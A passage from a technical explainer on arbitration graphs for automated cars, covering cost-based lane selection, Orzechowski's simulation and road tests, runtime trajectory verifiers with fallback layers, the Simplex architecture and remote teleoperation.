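along the road before it pulls out. Anyone who considers one second too short a reaction time can change that figure and see what follows.

### Why a fixed order fails for lanes

Follow Lane is applicable almost everywhere on the route, so if it ranked above Change Lane, the car would never change lanes. If both lane changes ranked above Follow Lane, the car would change lanes whenever there was a gap. On an empty two-lane road, it would move left, move back because the right lane was free, and repeat this until the road ended.

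A developer could still use a priority arbitrator by putting the route into the invocation condition, so that Change Lane may start only if the car needs the other lane for its next turn. This would probably have been enough for the simulated drive, because every lane change the paper describes there served the route. It would not be enough if the car had to weigh a faster lane against an extra lane change later. The conditions would then have to include that comparison, and each component would need information about the others.

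The conditions determine which options are applicable, and the cost arbitrator compares them. It computes each applicable option's command, estimates the command's cost, and chooses the option with the lowest estimated cost. This takes more computation than a priority arbitrator needs, since a priority arbitrator can stop at the first applicable option. But it lets developers see the estimated costs of the rejected options as well as the chosen one. For example, they can see that the car could have stayed in its lane, and how much higher the estimated cost of doing so was.

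### The cost formula and point E

For urban driving, Orzechowski and colleagues use three terms, all in kilometres per hour:

J = −v̂ + 10 · n, if the car stays in its lane

J = −v̂ + 10 · n + 5, if it changes lanes

Here v̂ is the car's expected average speed during the manoeuvre, and n is the number of lane changes the route will still require afterwards. A higher expected speed lowers the cost. Each remaining lane change adds 10, and changing lanes now adds 5.

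In the paper's example at point E on the route, the car is in the left lane but needs to be in the right lane to turn right. If it stays in the left lane, its corridor ends after 74 metres, at the last place where it could still change lanes. Changing lanes gives it a corridor of 243 metres.

| Option | Expected speed | Lane changes still needed | Charge for changing now | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
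| Follow Lane | 25.0 | 1 | 0 | −25.0 + 10.0 = −15.0 |
| Change Lane Right | 33.4 | 0 | 5.0 | −33.4 + 5.0 = −28.4 |

The lane change is cheaper by 13.4, so the car moves right.

The formula can be turned into simple rules that a person can check before the car drives. If a lane change brings the car one lane closer to its route, the car changes unless its expected speed in the new lane is at least 5 km/h lower. If the change makes no difference to the route, the expected speed in the new lane has to be more than 5 km/h higher. If the change takes the car one lane further from its route, the expected speed has to be more than 15 km/h higher.

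However, Orzechowski and colleagues estimate the expected speed from the length of the corridor and the speed limit, so slow traffic does not affect it. The car in the earlier example is approaching a delivery van at twice the van's speed. If its route went straight on and both lanes were equally long, it would stay behind the van for as long as the van was there. But its route turns left within 150 metres, so it would choose the left lane as soon as the gap there met the minimum distances and times, even without a van in front of it. If no such gap opened, it would stop at the last place where it could change lanes. Orzechowski suggests that after waiting a while, the car should plan a new route so that it doesn't block the road.

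At point E, the car expected to drive at 25.0 km/h in the left lane and 33.4 km/h in the other. The left lane's figure is low because the route ends that lane's corridor after 74 metres, not because of congestion. The route therefore affects the cost twice, through the charge of 10 and through the expected speed. Without the charge, staying would have a cost of −25.0 and changing a cost of −28.4, so the car would still change lanes.

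### Keeping the choice steady

If two costs are close together, small changes in the measurements could make the car waver between two manoeuvres. Orzechowski and colleagues mention that a hysteresis prevents this, but they give no formula for it. In its usual form, a hysteresis lets a new option replace the active one only if the new option is cheaper by at least a margin h:

J(new) < J(active) − h

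With a margin of 2, an active option with a cost of −30 would stay active if the alternative had a cost of −31 but would be replaced if the alternative had a cost of −33.

The cost arbitrator in Orzechowski's dissertation has no such term and chooses the option with the lowest cost. The published software would allow one. In KIT-MRT's *Task 4*, a tutorial in which the reader builds a cost arbitrator for Pac-Man, the cost function receives a flag that shows whether an option is already active. A developer could use this flag to lower the active option's cost by h, though the tutorial's own function doesn't use it.

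The lane change at point E shows why something like this is necessary. Once the car is more than halfway across, its position matches the right lane. Follow Lane then leads along that lane, with about the same expected speed as the lane change but without the added cost of 5. By the formula alone, Follow Lane therefore has the lower cost before the whole car is in the new lane. The commitment condition of Change Lane is still true, but the arbitrator would switch to Follow Lane unless the margin were larger than 5 or the developers had marked the lane change as non-interruptible. The early switch would do little harm here because both options lead into the right lane, but the turn signal might turn off too soon, since it is part of the lane-change command.

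Hysteresis also makes the log harder to read, because in some cycles the car will correctly continue with an option that is not the lowest-cost one. An investigator who sees only the costs would mistake this for a fault, so the log has to include the margin and the previously active option.

### The simulated drive

For the test, Orzechowski and colleagues used a much smaller graph than the one they proposed:

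- Automated Driving (priority)
  1. Park Near Goal
  2. Urban Driving (cost): Follow Lane, Change Lane Left, Change Lane Right
  3. Safe Stop

The simulated route was 5.7 kilometres long, with speed limits of 30, 50 and 60 km/h. It passed through 12 intersections and a roundabout and ended at a car park on the university campus. The simulator, CoInCar-Sim, has the same software interface as the institute's test car, so the team could move its program from one to the other.

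The car completed the route in 9 minutes and 40 seconds, an average of about 35 km/h. It changed lanes where the route required, stopped at the end and parked. An optimisation-based planner produced the trajectories for driving in lanes, and a planner that searches through randomly sampled movements produced those for parking. This supports the claim that a graph can combine different planning methods. The team added parking by defining its conditions and giving it a place in the graph, without changing any other component.

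At the end of the drive, control passes between components through their conditions, as in soccer. Follow Lane stops the car at the end of the route. Because the car is now stationary and close to a free parking space, Park Near Goal becomes applicable and takes over by priority. Once the car has parked, Park Near Goal is no longer applicable, and neither are the three urban components, because the car has left its route. Only Safe Stop remains, and it holds the car still.

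The drive was a much weaker test of how the graph handles traffic. Cross Intersection was not in the tested graph, so the car passed all 12 intersections by following or changing lanes. Orzechowski and colleagues note that lane following is enough at an intersection only if there is no other traffic. They mention no encounter with another vehicle during the drive. Orzechowski explains in the dissertation that the simulator's standard road users follow preset paths and do not react to the car. The drive therefore shows that the graph selects sensible manoeuvres for a route, but it hardly tests the gap thresholds that the safety of a lane change depends on.

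### A double lane change that nobody programmed

Just after point E, the car turned right onto a wider road and had to cross it to reach an exit lane on the other side. Between seconds 422 and 436 it made two lane changes in a row, although the developers had not written a component for a double lane change.

If the expected speed is the same in every lane, only the formula's other two terms affect the choice. When the car is two lanes away from its exit, staying in its lane has a cost of 20. Changing lanes has a cost of 15, made up of 10 for the lane change still to come and 5 for the current one, so the car changes lanes. Staying then has a cost of 10 and changing has a cost of 5, so the car changes lanes again.

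Orzechowski and colleagues count this as a strength, because complex behaviour arises from simple parts. The manoeuvre is also easy to trace afterwards, since each of the two decisions has its own conditions and costs. But nobody specified the manoeuvre beforehand, so no rule states how long the car should stay in the middle lane, or whether it should cross three or four lanes in the same way. Under the formula, it would cross them whenever the route required it and the gaps were large enough. A reader can work this out in advance, but only if they think to check.

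Orzechowski proposes deriving test scenarios from the operational design domain of each behaviour component, meaning the conditions for which its developers designed it. A catalogue made this way would contain many single lane changes to the left and right, but it could easily omit two in quick succession, because that manoeuvre does not belong to any one component. If the testers decided that the car should pause between lane changes, the developers could add a minimum waiting time to the invocation condition. The limit would then be visible in the code, but someone would first have to notice the double lane change.

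### Bertha on public roads

In summer 2020, an arbitration graph replaced the state machine on Bertha, the institute's test car. The graph was still in use for regular test drives on public roads when Orzechowski completed the dissertation in 2022. The main route is the one from the simulation and is 6 kilometres long, according to the dissertation. It has 12 intersections, a lane merge, a zebra crossing, three pedestrian crossings with traffic lights and a stretch where cars share their lane with trams. Orzechowski designed the components for driving this route in daylight and in nothing worse than moderate rain.

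Bertha's graph had the same structure as the one in the simulated test, with an emergency stop as its last option. Its cost arbitrator was simpler, comparing only each option's long-term cost for the route. This makes the costs easier to interpret, because a low cost can only mean that the manoeuvre suits the route.

Follow Lane did most of the driving, including stops at traffic lights and at places where the car had to give way. The graph could stop Bertha at a junction, but for safety reasons a person decided when it was safe to go on and released the stop line by hand. The road tests therefore provide no evidence that the graph can make this decision, which is one of the hardest in city driving.

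They do show a useful way to divide the task. Follow Lane stops at every stop line and waits until something removes the line from its corridor, so the car stays there if the person does nothing. In the dissertation, Orzechowski leaves this decision to Cross Intersection, which follows the same path as Follow Lane but ignores the next stop line. It becomes applicable only if the car can see far enough along the roads with right of way and no vehicle there is about to enter the shared area.

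Orzechowski considered a single component that would both stop at the line and drive on, but rejected it because an observer could not tell when or why the car was crossing. With separate components, the display changes from Follow Lane to Cross Intersection when the software decides to go, and the reasons are in the invocation condition. The commitment condition of Cross Intersection has its own hysteresis, so an approaching vehicle has to be closer to stop a crossing that has begun than to prevent one from starting. A graph with the single component would still have met the formal definition but would not have shown the decision to cross, so how much a graph reveals depends on how its designers divide the task.

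Orzechowski reports that the change from a state machine made it easier to develop and add manoeuvres, but the account of the road tests gives no supporting figures, such as the time needed to add a manoeuvre, the distance driven or the number of human interventions. *Mosaic* points out that earlier work had not evaluated arbitration graphs on real-world data with a widely recognised benchmark. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) keeps the basic design, with a priority arbitrator at the top and a cost arbitrator for urban driving.

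### How much a cost explains

Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of their new cost arbitrator. The costs of different components have to be comparable, which can make the components depend on one another. And if a cost combines too many aims, people can no longer understand the choice. The researchers advise developers to use cost arbitrators rarely and to keep the costs simple.

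Their design follows the second half of this advice better than the first. The proposed graph has three cost arbitrators, which together cover ordinary city driving, ordinary motorway driving and emergencies. In the simulated drive, a cost arbitrator made every choice from when the car left the campus until it stopped at the end of the route. The priority order, which is the easiest part of the graph to understand, mattered only for the last few metres.

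The components also already depend on one another. Follow Lane's developer decides where its corridor ends. A shorter corridor lowers the expected speed, which raises the cost of staying in the lane and makes lane changes more frequent. A developer who ended the corridor 20 metres earlier to make the car brake more gently would therefore also affect when it changes lanes, without editing Change Lane or the arbitrator. The modular design should prevent this kind of side effect.

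The weights raise a different problem. The penalties of 10 and 5 km/h express how much speed the car should give up to avoid a lane change. They can't be measured, and the paper does not derive them. For lane choice, a poor value leads at worst to a missed turn or an unnecessary lane change, provided that the gap conditions are sound. The problem is more serious in the emergency arbitrator, which chooses between braking and swerving by the expected damage. Orzechowski and colleagues give no formula for this damage. Any formula would have to weigh injuries to people inside the car, injuries to people outside it, and damage to property. The display could show that swerving had the lower figure, but people would still need to know, and accept, how the developers had arrived at it.

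Experiments would be needed to show whether people understand a car better when it uses such a graph. Orzechowski and colleagues call their evaluation explanatory, and in it they describe one drive and explain its decisions themselves. As the people who chose the weights, they are the least likely to misread the expected speeds at point E. The dissertation bases its case for transparency on the structure of the graph, particularly the separation between interpreting a situation and selecting an option. Both arguments are plausible, but neither work measures what another person can understand.

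In a direct test, researchers would plant the same faults in a state machine and an arbitration graph, then give recordings from both to engineers who had built neither. The researchers could compare how quickly and how often the engineers found the faults, and how well they predicted the car's next manoeuvre. Bertha would have suited this test because the institute had run both kinds of software on that car.

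## A risky lane change: checking commands and falling back

A cost arbitrator relies on the invocation conditions to keep dangerous options out of its comparison. Orzechowski used a simulation to test what happens when such a condition is wrong. The car has just turned into a road on the Karlsruhe test route and is driving at 18.5 km/h in the right lane, which soon ends. Another car is 5.8 metres behind it in the left lane, travelling at 25.6 km/h and accelerating. Orzechowski had altered the lane-change component so that its invocation condition accepted gaps as small as this one and its commitment condition stayed true until the car reached the left lane, whatever happened to the gap.

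At those speeds, the other car closes the gap in about three seconds. Change Lane Left became applicable 1.9 seconds into the scene and suited the route best, so the arbitrator chose it. The other car had right of way and did not react. At 5.3 seconds the two cars collided side to side. The arbitrator had followed its scheme correctly throughout, and its log would have shown that Change Lane Left was applicable and had the lowest cost.

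Orzechowski's dissertation addresses this by checking each command before the car carries it out. Spieker and colleagues developed the check into a general extension of the arbitration graph, which they published as a preprint in 2024 and presented at a conference in Vienna in October 2025. They argue that in a large system, where several teams write components using different methods, nobody can test every component in every situation.

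### The algorithm with a check

In the extended algorithm, an arbitrator works through these steps in every cycle:

1. Keep the applicable options.
2. Sort them by the arbitrator's scheme, for example by priority or cost, into a list a₀, a₁, and so on.
3. Compute the command u of the first option.
4. Pass the command to the verifier V, which returns ν = V(u). A result of 0 means that the command has passed.
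5. If it has passed, return it. Otherwise, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next option.
6. If no option passes, return an error value instead of a command.

An arbitrator lower in the graph does the same, so if all its options fail, the arbitrator above it tries its own next option. Developers can use different verifiers at different levels and run the slow ones only at the top.

Designers could also put the check into the invocation conditions, but each condition would then have to compute a trajectory to decide whether its component may start. A separate verifier also applies the same standard to every component, which makes an inspector's job easier because one set of checks limits what dozens of components can do. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the safety of the system then depends mainly on the assumptions behind the verifiers.

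Checking several commands takes time. Orzechowski allows 200 milliseconds for a cycle, of which the components may use 180. The software tests all conditions in parallel. Except under a cost arbitrator, it computes commands only for the best few options, for example three. A component that misses its deadline returns an error, and the arbitrator moves on to another option.

Each component also sends its arbitrator a regular signal that it is still running. If the signal stops, the arbitrator restarts the component. If this happens too often, the arbitrator removes the component from its list. The graph in the car may then differ from the diagram an inspector has studied, so the log has to record removals too.

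### Three verifiers

Orzechowski uses three verifiers for driving:

| Verifier | What it checks | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The trajectory uses the right coordinate system, has at least two points, at least one of them in the future, and has equal time steps and correctly scaled orientations | A programming error |
| Drivable | Speed, acceleration, jerk, steering angle, turning rate and sideways acceleration stay within the limits of a simple vehicle model | A bend too tight for the car |
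| Safe | The car could still reach a safe state without a collision, even if other road users did the worst that the assumptions allow | A lane change into too small a gap |

Each verifier returns its own error value, so engineers can see from a log which check a command failed. This is more informative than an invocation condition, which returns only true or false.

Spieker and colleagues merge the first two verifiers into one and say that it also checks traffic rules. The dissertation lists no traffic rules for either verifier. Going by its lists, a trajectory through a red light could pass all three checks if the junction was empty and the car had a clear view of it.

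### A way out of every manoeuvre

For the safety check, each component has to return a planned trajectory, which carries out the manoeuvre, and a fail-safe trajectory, which brings the car to a safe state. In Orzechowski's tests, the fail-safe trajectory was full braking along the planned path. The two trajectories are identical for the first two planning intervals, because the software can switch to the fail-safe trajectory only in the next cycle, and the switch takes effect one interval after that. At five cycles per second, the shared part lasts 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

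Only the fail-safe trajectory has to pass the safety check. A planned lane change may therefore lead through a place that another car could reach by then, say in the plan's fifth second, provided that the automated car can still brake in time after the part that the planned and fail-safe trajectories share. By the fifth second, the software will have repeated the check many times with newer data.

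The argument that this keeps the car safe is a proof by induction. Suppose the car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory. In each cycle, the software either finds a new command with a verified fail-safe trajectory or switches to the fail-safe trajectory it already has, so the car always has a verified way to stop. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which uses the same argument for planning where something blocks the view, assumes that the car starts with a safe trajectory and that the calculated area where others could go is either exact or too large.

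*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) also assumes a reliable planning frequency. If a planning cycle is late, the car continues along the planned trajectory past the point where the fail-safe trajectory branches off.

### Where the others could be

The remaining ingredient is a prediction of where other road users could be. Orzechowski uses a method that Matthias Althoff and a colleague published in 2016. For each road user and each short time interval τ, the software computes a worst-case occupancy, which is the whole area that the road user could occupy during that interval. It then compares this area with the one that the car would cover on its fail-safe trajectory. The trajectory is safe if

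B_car(τ) ∩ B_others(τ) = ∅

for every interval up to the planning horizon, which was 8 seconds in the tests. In words, the two areas must never overlap.

An exact calculation would be too slow, so the method computes two areas that are each too large and keeps only the part they have in common. The first follows from acceleration alone. If a road user has speed v and can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after t seconds its centre is somewhere in a circle with radius ½ · a · t² around the point v · t ahead. The car behind in the lane-change scene is travelling at 7.1 metres per second. With a = 10 metres per second squared, a value from an example by Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, the circle extends

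7.1 + 5 = 12.1 metres ahead after one second, and

14.2 + 20 = 34.2 metres ahead after two.

The second area follows the lanes and includes a top speed, with a suggested value of 110% of the speed limit. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, this reduces the two-second distance to about 27 metres.

The method also assumes that road users don't reverse in a lane, don't leave the lanes and paths meant for traffic, and cross markings only where the rules allow it. Before the car drives, a reader can consider whether these assumptions hold on a particular road. Orzechowski would prefer a method with looser assumptions that, for example, allows for buses sticking out of their lane.

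Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer extended the method to road users that the car cannot see. At each relevant edge of the car's field of view, the software places an imaginary vehicle that could be anywhere along the edge and have any speed or direction within set ranges. The car then has to approach a junction with a blocked view so that it could still avoid a vehicle emerging from behind the obstacle. The software ignores anything hidden behind the car in its own lane, because the driver behind is normally to blame for a rear-end collision.

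*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this kind of guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, even though other road users may do anything the traffic rules allow. Pek and Althoff showed in driving experiments with a BMW 7-series test car that the calculation is fast enough for a real vehicle. The check also works regardless of how a trajectory was planned. *SanDRA* (2025) uses such a check on driving decisions made by a large language model, and its guarantee likewise holds only under the assumed traffic rules and models.

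### Three fallback layers

When a command fails verification, the arbitrator first tries its other applicable options. Orzechowski's test graph also contains three components that serve only as fallback layers:

1. Continue Last Maneuver repeats the trajectory planned in the previous cycle, as long as it is still drivable and not too old. It has to compute a new fail-safe trajectory to go with it.
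2. Fail Safe Fallback follows the last verified fail-safe trajectory.
3. Emergency Stop brakes as hard as possible in a straight line.

The first of these, Continue Last Maneuver, prevents a brief fault from making the car switch manoeuvres. Suppose Follow Lane fails for a single cycle while a lane change is possible but leads away from the route. Continue Last Maneuver keeps the car in its lane when it would otherwise begin the lane change, and Follow Lane has probably recovered by the next cycle. Continue Last Maneuver therefore belongs to the cost arbitrator for urban driving, alongside the ordinary manoeuvres. The other two layers are at the bottom of the top arbitrator's list.

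The first two layers have to pass the verifiers like any other option, but Emergency Stop is exempt so that the car always has an action available. Emergency Stop needs only the car's own current state, not the map or a view of other road users. If that state is missing too, the control software has to brake by itself.

The printed algorithm leaves out this exemption. It carries out a command only if the command has passed its check, so a literal implementation would do nothing when Emergency Stop is needed.

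An unverified last resort deserves close inspection because nothing else checks it. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop. If it brakes in a straight line on a bend with a 50-metre radius, it ends up about 1.5 metres outside its path, possibly in the oncoming lane. Orzechowski also points out that stopping can endanger traffic more than a manoeuvre designed for the situation, for example if the car halts in front of roadworks it could have driven past.

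### The same lane change with verification

Orzechowski repeated the lane-change scene with the same faulty component and the verifiers switched on. At 1.9 seconds, Change Lane Left was again applicable and suited the route best. But the area covered by its fail-safe trajectory overlapped with the worst-case occupancy of the car behind, so the arbitrator rejected the lane change and chose Follow Lane. The automated car slowed down, let the other car pass, and changed lanes behind it at 8.2 seconds, when the command passed the check. The two cars were never less than 0.6 metres apart.

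The collision in the first run needed two faulty conditions. Spieker and colleagues mention only the invocation condition, but Orzechowski had also removed the gap check from the commitment condition. With that check in place, the lane-change component might have aborted the manoeuvre itself before the collision.

Spieker and colleagues write that their method significantly reduces accident risk. Their experiment uses one constructed scene, with and without verification. It shows that the mechanism works when another car is visible, has right of way and stays in its lane. To measure a reduction in risk, researchers would need many scenes that represent real traffic and data on how often faults like this one occur.

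Verification can also hide a fault. In the second run, the invocation condition was still faulty, but a passenger would have noticed nothing unusual. The only sign was that the arbitrator rejected Change Lane Left for about a second, from 1.9 to 3.0 seconds. To correct such faults, developers therefore have to search their logs for rejected commands, even after drives that went well. A component whose commands often fail the safety check probably has a condition that is too permissive.

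### Damaged trajectories

Other experiments tested commands that no car could follow. The planners in the simulation hardly ever produced such commands, so Orzechowski deliberately corrupted their trajectories. In randomly chosen cycles, the software moved a third of the points 0.5 metres to the left and another third 0.5 metres to the right, which made the path zigzag. Detecting this required only the "valid" and "drivable" verifiers, and the stress test left out the safety check.

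The stress test took place at the junction just before the scene of the risky lane change. The car had to move into a turning lane, follow it for about 50 metres and join the traffic on the other road. Each ordinary component had a 50% chance of returning a damaged trajectory. In the endurance test, the chance was 10% and the car had to drive the whole 6.04-kilometre route.

| Damaged | Verification | Result | Time | Average speed |
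|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | The car swerved and had up to three wheels outside its corridor | Over 90 s | 10 km/h |
| 50% | Yes | The car stayed in its corridor | 34.1 s | 26 km/h |
| 10% | No | The car left its corridor several times and got stuck after 5.47 km | 1,365 s | 14 km/h |
| 10% | Yes | The car completed the route | 818 s | 27 km/h |

Without verification, the car was slow because its speed controller treated the zigzags as a series of sharp bends and slowed down for them. In the endurance test, the swerving eventually took the car into the wrong lane, from which it could no longer make its last turn.

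Continue Last Maneuver handled most of the failures in the verified runs, as one would expect if each cycle's damage is independent of the last. At a damage rate of 50%, the chance that a component fails five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At five cycles per second, the 34-second drive has about 170 cycles, so it should include two or three failures lasting a second or longer. In the actual run, the car switched to its fail-safe trajectory a few times, when the last manoeuvre had become too old.

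Real faults are often harder to recover from or detect. A planner that cannot handle an unusual kerb will fail in every cycle until the car has passed it, so repeating the last trajectory helps only briefly. Zigzags are easy to detect, but if all the points had moved 0.5 metres in the same direction, the path would have been smooth but too close to the next lane, and the "drivable" verifier could have accepted it.

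The endurance test also included no other road users, because the simulator could not bring them in at the right moments on such a long drive. The test is good evidence that the graph copes with undrivable commands over several kilometres, but it provides no evidence about how the graph handles traffic. No experiment in the dissertation combines damaged trajectories, the safety check and a long drive among other vehicles.

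### Too careful, and not careful enough

The worst-case occupancies can make a car too cautious. They allow for the possibility that every road user does the worst at the same moment, and they grow quickly with time. In the example above, the possible positions of the car behind extend 12 metres ahead after one second and 27 metres after two. In dense traffic, a car that needs a lane free of these occupancies may wait a long time, passing up gaps that most human drivers would use. Orzechowski acknowledges that this could make the system less efficient and less acceptable to its users.

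As an alternative, Orzechowski suggests checking each danger separately. Each component would have to supply one fail-safe trajectory in case an oncoming car swerves, another in case a child runs into the road, and a third in case the vehicle in front brakes hard. The car could then drive less cautiously and prepare for people who break the rules. But it might have no safe trajectory if two of these happened together, for example if the oncoming car swerved to avoid the child.

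In another respect, the check is not cautious enough, because it predicts worst-case occupancies only for road users who have right of way. If a cyclist is about to ride through a red light, the car's trajectory may pass the check even though the car has detected the cyclist. Orzechowski expects the car would probably share the blame for a resulting collision if it did not react properly. As a first step, the dissertation proposes a best-case prediction for road users without right of way, so that the car would at least avoid the places they will occupy even if they behave well.

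Developers can choose between these errors by changing the assumptions, but they cannot remove both. Assuming stronger acceleration or more rule-breaking makes the car stop and wait more often, while assuming less means the guarantee covers fewer situations. Developers at least write this choice down, and it applies to every component.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of backing up a complex controller with a simple, trusted one is older than arbitration graphs. The Simplex architecture dates from the late 1990s, and according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers safely test new controllers on critical systems and update running software.

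The Simplex architecture has three parts. The complex controller performs well but has no guarantees. The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the safety controller when the complex one is about to lead the system into danger. The module can switch back to the complex controller once the system is stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

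*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The complex controller can even be a human. In an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the safety controller rolls an aircraft level and pulls it up if the pilot is about to hit the ground.

Deciding when to switch is the hard part. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a version in which the decision module calculates what could happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If any of the possible states is dangerous, the module switches to the safety controller at once. Orzechowski's safety check follows the same logic, with the planned trajectory in place of the complex controller and the fail-safe trajectory in place of the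 safety controller.

In the classical design, engineers verify the safety controller before the system operates, usually for a defined region of states. In the arbitration graph, nobody has proved that a component will always supply a good fail-safe trajectory, so the software checks each trajectory as it arrives and keeps the last one that passed.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that a Simplex system can be safe on this basis. Their checks during operation replace advance verification of the safety controller, so both controllers can be neural networks. In one case study, such networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. This variant is the closest to an arbitration graph with verifiers, and its proof supports Orzechowski's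 induction argument.

An arbitration graph also has more than two options. When a classical Simplex system rejects a lane change, it hands control to its safety controller, which might stop the car. The graph can instead select Follow Lane, as it did in the experiment, and keep the car moving. Strict checks are more tolerable when a rejected command doesn't have to lead to an emergency manoeuvre.

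### A mistake that every layer shares

Orzechowski distinguishes two ways of providing alternatives. Redundancy means running several copies of the same component, which helps if the component uses random starting values and fails with one of them. Diversity means solving the same task by different methods. To merge into dense traffic, for example, the graph could try a trained network first, then numerical optimisation, then a simple formula for following the car ahead. A design error in one method would probably not affect the others.

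Suppose that each method fails to find a safe trajectory past a pedestrian in 10% of encounters and that the failures are independent. With n methods, the chance that all of them fail is

0.1ⁿ

or 0.1% for three methods. Now suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000, perception misses the pedestrian. All the methods use the same environment model, so they all plan as if the road were clear. The chance that no method provides a safe trajectory is then

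0.001 + 0.999 · 0.1ⁿ

| Methods | Independent failures only | With the missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Adding the fourth method cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten in the middle column, but by a factor of less than two in the last. The failure rate cannot fall below the 0.1% that comes from perception, however many methods the developers add.

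If the pedestrian is in the environment model and all the methods fail, the verifier rejects their trajectories and the car falls back to braking. If the pedestrian is missing from the model, the verifier has no occupancy to compare the trajectory with, so the first option passes and the car drives on. Emergency Stop does not help, because the arbitrator uses it only when every option above it has failed.

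Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer acknowledge this dependence. Their method needs reliable localisation, a correct map, and reliable detection of obstacles and hidden areas, though it does not need good predictions of what other road users intend. The dissertation's experiments did not test this dependence, because they altered trajectories and conditions but never removed a road user from the environment model.

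Simplex systems have the same weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so safety depends on the other two parts working correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to related faults, which are common in components that use machine learning. It therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception, where a second method or a different kind of sensor can detect an obstacle that the first one missed. In an arbitration graph, such a check would have to come before the environment model or give the verifier its own data.

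If the car hit a pedestrian it had not detected, the graph's log would show that a component was applicable, that its command passed all three checks and that no fallback layer was used. To find the cause, investigators would need the raw sensor data from the seconds before the crash.

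## A blocked lane: the remote operator as a behaviour component

The fallback layers can bring a car to a safe stop but cannot get it moving again. If a concrete barrier has fallen off a truck and solid lines rule out a lane change, Follow Lane holds the car in front of the barrier for as long as it lies there. For such cases, companies with driverless cars employ remote operators who look at the car's camera images and help it over a mobile network. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues from KIT and the Technical University of Munich added this help to an arbitration graph as another behaviour component, called Teleoperation.

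### First place in the list

The researchers used a simplified version of the graph in Orzechowski's dissertation and made Teleoperation the first option in the top-level priority arbitrator. If Teleoperation ranked below Urban Driving, the arbitrator would never select it, because Follow Lane remains applicable in front of an obstacle and would keep the car stopped.

Two conditions determine when the operator is in charge:

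- Teleoperation may start if the car's speed is zero and has been zero for at least 25 seconds.
- It may continue until the operator hands back control.

The first condition becomes false as soon as the car moves, so without the second, Follow Lane would take over again within the first metre, with the obstacle still ahead. The second also prevents the car from returning to automated driving without a person's explicit consent.

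Adding Teleoperation required no edits to Follow Lane, the arbitrators or the planner. This was the main aim, since developers usually build remote assistance deep into one driving system, where it is hard to maintain or transfer. The addition still changes Follow Lane's behaviour. Follow Lane used to wait at a stop line or in a queue for as long as necessary, but Teleoperation now interrupts it after 25 seconds.

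### Editing the planner's limits

A remote operator can draw the whole trajectory, including its speed, or set a few waypoints for the car's planner to connect. Le Large and colleagues chose a third method, collaborative planning, in which the operator changes the planner's limits and the planner computes a trajectory within them. They expect this to be less demanding for the operator and less sensitive to human error and network faults.

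The planner is one that other components in the graph already use. It looks for a trajectory that makes as much progress as possible along a reference path, usually the middle of the lane, without straying far from it. Let θ be the distance travelled along this path and e the car's sideways offset from it, with positive values to the left. The limits are then

θ ≤ θ_stop

E_right(θ) + R ≤ e ≤ E_left(θ) − R

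where θ_stop is the point that the car must not pass, E_right and E_left are the edges of the drivable area, and R is the radius of the circles that represent the car's shape. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, with R = 1 metre, the car's centre may be up to 0.75 metres from the middle. If the operator adds a shoulder 2.5 metres wide on the right, it may be up to 3.25 metres to the right. The operator's screen shows these limits as lines on a map of the surroundings, below the camera picture.

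### The manhole cover and the barrier

The researchers tried the component in two simulated scenes on the Karlsruhe test route. In the first, steam or smoke rises from a manhole cover, and the perception software reports an obstacle that blocks the lane.

| Time | What happens | Active component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car approaches the manhole cover | Follow Lane |
| 6 s | The car stops in front of it | Follow Lane |
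| 31 s | The 25 seconds are over, and the software requests an operator | Teleoperation |
| 57 s | The operator moves θ_stop to a point beyond the manhole cover, and the planner proposes a trajectory | Teleoperation |
| 61 s | The operator approves the trajectory, and the car drives over the cover | Teleoperation |
| 78 s | The operator hands back control | Follow Lane |

While the operator studies the scene, Teleoperation sends the controller a trajectory that keeps the car stationary. If the operator dislikes the proposed trajectory, they have to change the limits again and wait for another. After approving a trajectory, the operator watches the car throughout the drive and can stop it at any time. The software keeps resending the approval during the drive to guard against connection errors.

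In the second scene, the fallen barrier is a real obstacle, and the car cannot pass it without breaking a traffic rule. The operator draws a polygon over the shoulder, the software adds this area to the drivable space, and the planner finds a path around the barrier. Once the car is back in its lane, the operator hands over to Follow Lane as before.

### What standing still does not tell

The graph records responsibility very clearly. An investigator can see the second at which a person took charge, the limit that person changed and the moment of approval. A reader can also tell in advance that no operator will change the car's path during normal driving, because Teleoperation cannot start until the car has stood still for 25 seconds.

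That is also the design's main weakness. The car stood in front of the manhole cover for 55 seconds and alerted no one for the first 25. Such delays matter on a real street. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless cars that did harm by stopping, including one that reportedly blocked an ambulance near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas. A car that stops in front of a fire station needs help well before 25 seconds have passed.

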